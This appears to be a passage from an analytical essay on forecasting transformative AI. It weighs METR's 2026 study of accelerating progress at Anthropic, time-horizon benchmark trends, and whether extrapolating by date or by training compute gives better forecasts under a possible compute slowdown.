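In November 2026 METR published a study that bears on the dispute. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The company's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined benchmark score since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

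METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for AI's role. If the guess is right, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues calculated that this speedup is five months ahead of AI 2027, the scenario their group published in 2025, and gave that as the reason for their new forecast.

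This estimate measures the speed of AI progress, which differs from how much more work people get done because research also depends on compute. Kwa's formula converts one into the other. Even with the greatest weight on labour that he allows, making research 1.7 times faster requires people to get about 4.5 times as much work done, which means AI is doing 78% of the tasks. At the start of the year, he put that share at 25% to 50%. Either automation advanced very quickly in 2026, or labour matters more than he assumed, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

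Applying the same conversion to METR's wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, again with an 80% share, gives an uplift of 1.2 to 14 and automation of 20% to 93%. So the best uplift evidence of 2026 makes the slowest forecasts less likely but does not yet give the tight interval that Kwa hoped for.

### Benchmarks, judgement and real work

METR also updated its time horizons that month, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

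The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train models most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check whether a model chose a good research direction.

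Kwa's model treats this kind of judgement as a continuation of coding, so a lag in judgement could flatten his curve well before 99%. The AI Futures Model treats it separately as "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Evidence on research taste is mixed. AI Futures Project cites another group's preliminary results, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

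AI also performs worse on real work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stays that size, real work lags the trend by a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half at the current pace. By Kwa's conversion, that is almost three orders of magnitude of effective compute. Naam also found that the gap grew between June and October, so real work may fall further behind. The gap is a stronger objection to forecasts that use a fixed time horizon than to those that use uplift, which already reflects how useful AI is in practice.

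### How much of the narrowing is real

Most of these forecasts give dates for milestones that come before transformative AI (automated coding, a superhuman AI researcher or 99% automation of AI research), so a forecaster has to add the time from there to transformative AI. Cotra's 2022 argument implies that this time would be short. Kwa regards his model's result, a 300-fold to 3,000-fold increase in research output by 2035, as clearly transformative. But others may reasonably expect a much longer delay because of the time needed by laboratories, factories and regulators.

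Even the AI part of that interval is uncertain. At the end of 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years. In some of the model's runs this transition takes months, while in others progress stops accelerating until more compute becomes available.

A rough calculation shows how much of the narrowing remains when these links are included. The uncertainty in Kwa's model has a standard deviation of 1.25 orders of magnitude. If the step from automated AI research to transformative AI adds an independent uncertainty of 2 orders, the combined standard deviation is about 2.4, roughly half of the 4.6 for the anchors. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that the whole approach is wrong, for example because judgement doesn't improve along the same curve, and that the forecaster then falls back on a distribution as wide as the anchors. The standard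 deviation rises to about 3.1, even if both distributions have the same centre.

On these assumptions, about a third of the original uncertainty is gone, and much of the rest is now about how benchmarks, automation and transformative effects are linked. The range narrows more for automated AI research alone. The remaining uncertainty is also easier to reduce than the original was. Cotra had no experiment in 2020 that could measure horizon length, but METR can repeat its study of Anthropic, and within a year researchers can check the uplift that Kwa's curve predicts.

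## What compute figures add once capabilities are measured

A forecaster can leave compute out entirely by plotting METR's measured time horizons by date and extending the line to predict the year in which AI will complete tasks of a given length. This is the strongest remaining version of the argument against tracking compute, because it doesn't need an estimate of how much compute transformative AI requires, which is enormously uncertain.

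### Extending the trend by date or by compute

Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. Two forecasters want to predict when the horizon will have doubled six more times, from one working day to about three months. One extrapolates by date, using three doublings a year, and the other by effective compute, using three doublings per order of magnitude.

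| Future growth in effective compute, in orders a year | Forecast by date | Forecast by compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 0.75 | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4 years |

If the horizon has been doubling r times a year, the date-based forecast for n more doublings is n ÷ r years. The compute-based forecast is

(n ÷ r) × (past growth ÷ future growth),

with growth in orders of magnitude a year. The two agree exactly while growth is steady. Today's level of compute appears in neither formula, so if every published estimate were too low by a factor of three, both forecasts would stay the same.

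The compute-based forecaster has to predict how fast effective compute will grow, including the part that comes from better methods. Researchers often estimate that part from capability gains over time, so their estimates may add little to what the date-based forecaster already knows. Chip sales, construction and company budgets, however, provide separate evidence about physical compute.

### Why past data rarely settles the choice

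When compute grows by the same factor each year, a straight line fits time horizons as well against the logarithm of compute as against the date. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* plots OpenAI's time horizons and research compute from 2018 to 2025. Both are roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, with nearly the same slope.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 38 language models. They fitted each method to earlier models and used it to predict the benchmark scores of the best later ones. Some methods predicted the score directly, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and converted that into a score.

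| Method | Typical error using training compute | Typical error using release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through users' ratings of chatbots | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through a combined score on other benchmarks | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Forecasts based on release dates did better than those based on compute in two of the three comparisons, including the one with the smallest error. But few of the models were at the frontier, so the errors are noisy. The compute figures also didn't account for better methods, while a release date reflects both better methods and larger training runs. The models came from years when compute grew quickly, so the test couldn't measure how well date-based forecasts perform when that growth slows.

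It is more informative to compare models that came out at about the same time but used very different amounts of compute. When Pimpale and colleagues directly predicted the scores of all the models, not just the best ones, the typical error was about 10 points using compute and 15 using dates. Small and large models released in the same month usually score differently, and the release date can't account for that difference.

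Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used this kind of variation on a larger scale. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then estimated the effect of compute, controlling for release period and developer. Ten times more compute would typically raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of the best early model, Llama 2 70B, and 88% of the performance of the best late model, GPT-4.5. Over the same period, better methods available to everyone improved performance only as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have. Mertens and colleagues conclude that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute growth does.

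The 88% may be too high. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. By their formula, Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10²⁷, eight times the largest run that Epoch AI lists. If they overestimated GPT-4.5's compute, they also attributed too much of its score to scale. Their data also end before reinforcement learning took up most of the compute used in training. Compute clearly matters when other things are equal, but that doesn't establish how much progress would slow if compute grew more slowly.

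### Forecasts with slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* addresses that question with a simple model. A system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and researchers improve their methods by running experiments, which also take compute. Once growth has settled into a steady pattern, the model gives

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute).

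- γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
- λ measures how much faster methods improve when researchers have more compute for experiments.
- β measures how much harder further improvements become as methods get better.

If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the horizon does too, because algorithmic progress slows along with training.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* tests part of this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within a family use nearly the same methods, so the comparison isolates compute. The logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, though it levels off somewhat for the largest models. The estimated γ is 0.454, so ten times more compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, or one and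 a half doublings.

The forecast then uses OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches the same horizon at 80% success seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon starts shorter and so has more doublings left when growth slows. If returns to compute also diminish, as the levelling off may indicate, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% success grows from two years to seven.

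These delays depend on algorithmic progress being limited by compute rather than researchers. When the model also accounts for human researchers, halving compute growth still slows horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. But in the model, AI researchers can't speed up progress without more compute. In its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected a milder effect because developers would partly make up for limits on compute by investing more in algorithms. METR also expected AI to take over much AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

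The model assumes that a slowdown in compute slows AI progress at once. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that AI progress would slow perhaps two to three years after compute does. With a lag that long, the six doublings in the example would still take two years, and the date-based forecaster would be right even though compute growth had halved.

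So far, the trend has sped up instead of slowing. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but by late 2026 they had reached roughly a working week and were doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would reach one month about seven months later, in mid-2027, before the forecast slowdown begins. Extending the old trend by date would have missed this acceleration. Relying on training compute would have missed it too, since METR found that faster growth in compute could not explain the speed-up at Anthropic.

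The relationship between compute and capability may also have changed. If γ is still 0.454, a doubling every 3.6 months requires effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year. Training compute grows about fivefold, so methods would have to improve about 32-fold, which is high but within Ho's range of 2 to 50. Alternatively, a tenfold increase in compute may now raise capability more than it did in 2025.

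Estimates of how much capability an order of magnitude of effective compute adds vary widely. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* measures the gain against the spread of ability among people in a profession. GPT-4, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3.5, scored about one standard deviation higher on exams designed for people. Other comparisons, based on the game of Go and on human brain size, suggest two to six standard deviations per order of magnitude. A compute-based forecast therefore has its own uncertain conversion rate from compute to capability, though a forecaster who fits that rate to recent time horizons needs it to stay stable only over the remaining doublings.

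### Google's above-trend model

More compute may have moved Google's Gemini 4 Argon model above its capability trend. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to the news site Decrypt, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google's internal capability index had been rising steadily, and the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

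Independent tests confirm a large jump. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the model 53 points on its intelligence index, 12 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 more than Google's previous model outside the smaller Flash class. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 53. A forecaster who extended the trend in the industry's best scores didn't need to know about Google's compute, whereas one who extended Google's own scores would have predicted too low a score.

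Google's explanation is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison because it combines compute with organisational changes. It may also be incomplete, since The News International reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the lab, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

### Why the late dates spread out

Most forecasters expect compute to grow more slowly in the 2030s than it does now, which affects late dates more than early ones. The next table again assumes three doublings per order of magnitude. In the last column, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for four years, then by half an order a year.

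| Doublings still needed | Orders of magnitude | Wait if growth is steady | Wait if growth halves after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 12 | 4 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 18 | 6 | 6 years | 8 years |
| 24 | 8 | 8 years | 12 years |

A forecaster who expects to need 12 doublings, give or take six, gets a range of two to six years if growth is steady and two to eight if it slows. The central estimate is four years in both cases, but slowing growth makes the late side of the range twice as long as the early side. A forecaster who estimates dates directly will miss this skew unless they add it by hand.

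Because of the skew, new evidence can also make a forecaster less certain about the date. When a reader asked AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast, one of the forecasters replied that it should on average, but that evidence for later dates might widen the range, partly because compute and the human workforce grow more slowly in later years. In the table, not knowing whether 6 or 12 doublings are needed leaves the date uncertain by two years, compared with four years for 18 or 24 doublings.

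How much a slowdown matters therefore depends on how far away the milestone is. If AI's time horizon starts at one working week and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach Kokotajlo's one-year threshold for an automated coder in about 20 months and Lifland's 125-year threshold in nearly four years. If the growth rate halves two years from now, Lifland's date moves almost two years later, while Kokotajlo's doesn't change. The path of compute after 2028 therefore matters only for Lifland's forecast.

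### Signs of models that nobody has released

Outsiders can benchmark only the models they can use, and the best model inside a company may be months ahead of those. Leading benchmarks also often saturate within two years, as Sarma and colleagues note, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Compute has no maximum value, and outsiders can see some of it before a model exists, because data centres take a long time to build.

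Power capacity gives a rough limit on the size of a training run. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If each gigawatt supports 700,000 chips and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a hundred-day run on all of them would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the largest known run. But developers also need chips for experiments and serving users. If a tenth of the chips went to the run, it would use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider who knew the power capacity exactly would still be unsure of the size of the run by about an order of magnitude.

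It can also be hard to tell who is using a company's compute. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* reports that Google sold enormous amounts of compute to Gemini's competitors on long-term contracts. An estimate of Gemini's next training run based on Google's total compute would have included chips that those competitors were using.

Some analysts try to infer more from the hardware. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argued from the memory in Nvidia's systems that, unless OpenAI found other chips, it could serve models as large as its competitors' only during a window in 2026 and then not again until late 2028 or 2029. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon tied during that window, but this is little evidence for or against the argument, because two models with the same score can differ greatly in size.

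Even knowing that a training run is under way helps little in predicting when the model will be released. In July 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that it was training Gemini 4 and called the run its most ambitious so far. The forecasting company FutureSearch knew this when it gave the model about a 90% chance of general release by the end of 2027. It gave only a 10% chance of release by about March 2027, but Google released Argon to the public on 13 October 2026, five months earlier.

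The size of a training run also doesn't determine what the model can do. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, with the earlier GPT-4o. On three science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times more training compute. At recent growth rates, training compute takes almost a year and a half to grow that much, and nobody could have detected the gain by counting chips. Compute is better evidence that a developer could have a much larger model than that it has a much more capable one.

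### When compute can be left out

A forecaster looking only a year or two ahead loses little by ignoring compute. Developers have already bought or ordered most of the chips they will use in that time, and if Redwood Research is right about the lag, a slowdown in compute growth that began today would hardly affect the models of 2027.

Small changes in compute growth don't matter much either. OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. That is about a sixth less growth a year, measured in orders of magnitude. If time horizons slowed in proportion, six doublings would take 2.4 years instead of 2. Being unsure by even two doublings about how many are needed adds a larger error to the forecast.

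Longer forecasts can safely leave out compute only if its growth stays steady or progress no longer depends on it. AI that speeds up research without needing more chips could keep the trend going through a slowdown in compute growth, but nobody has yet seen whether it would. Forecasters who want to know what developers' unreleased models can do now need either compute figures or direct access to the models, like the access METR had at Anthropic.

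Steady growth is also something that a forecaster has to check. That takes only an occasional look at chip sales, budgets and construction plans.
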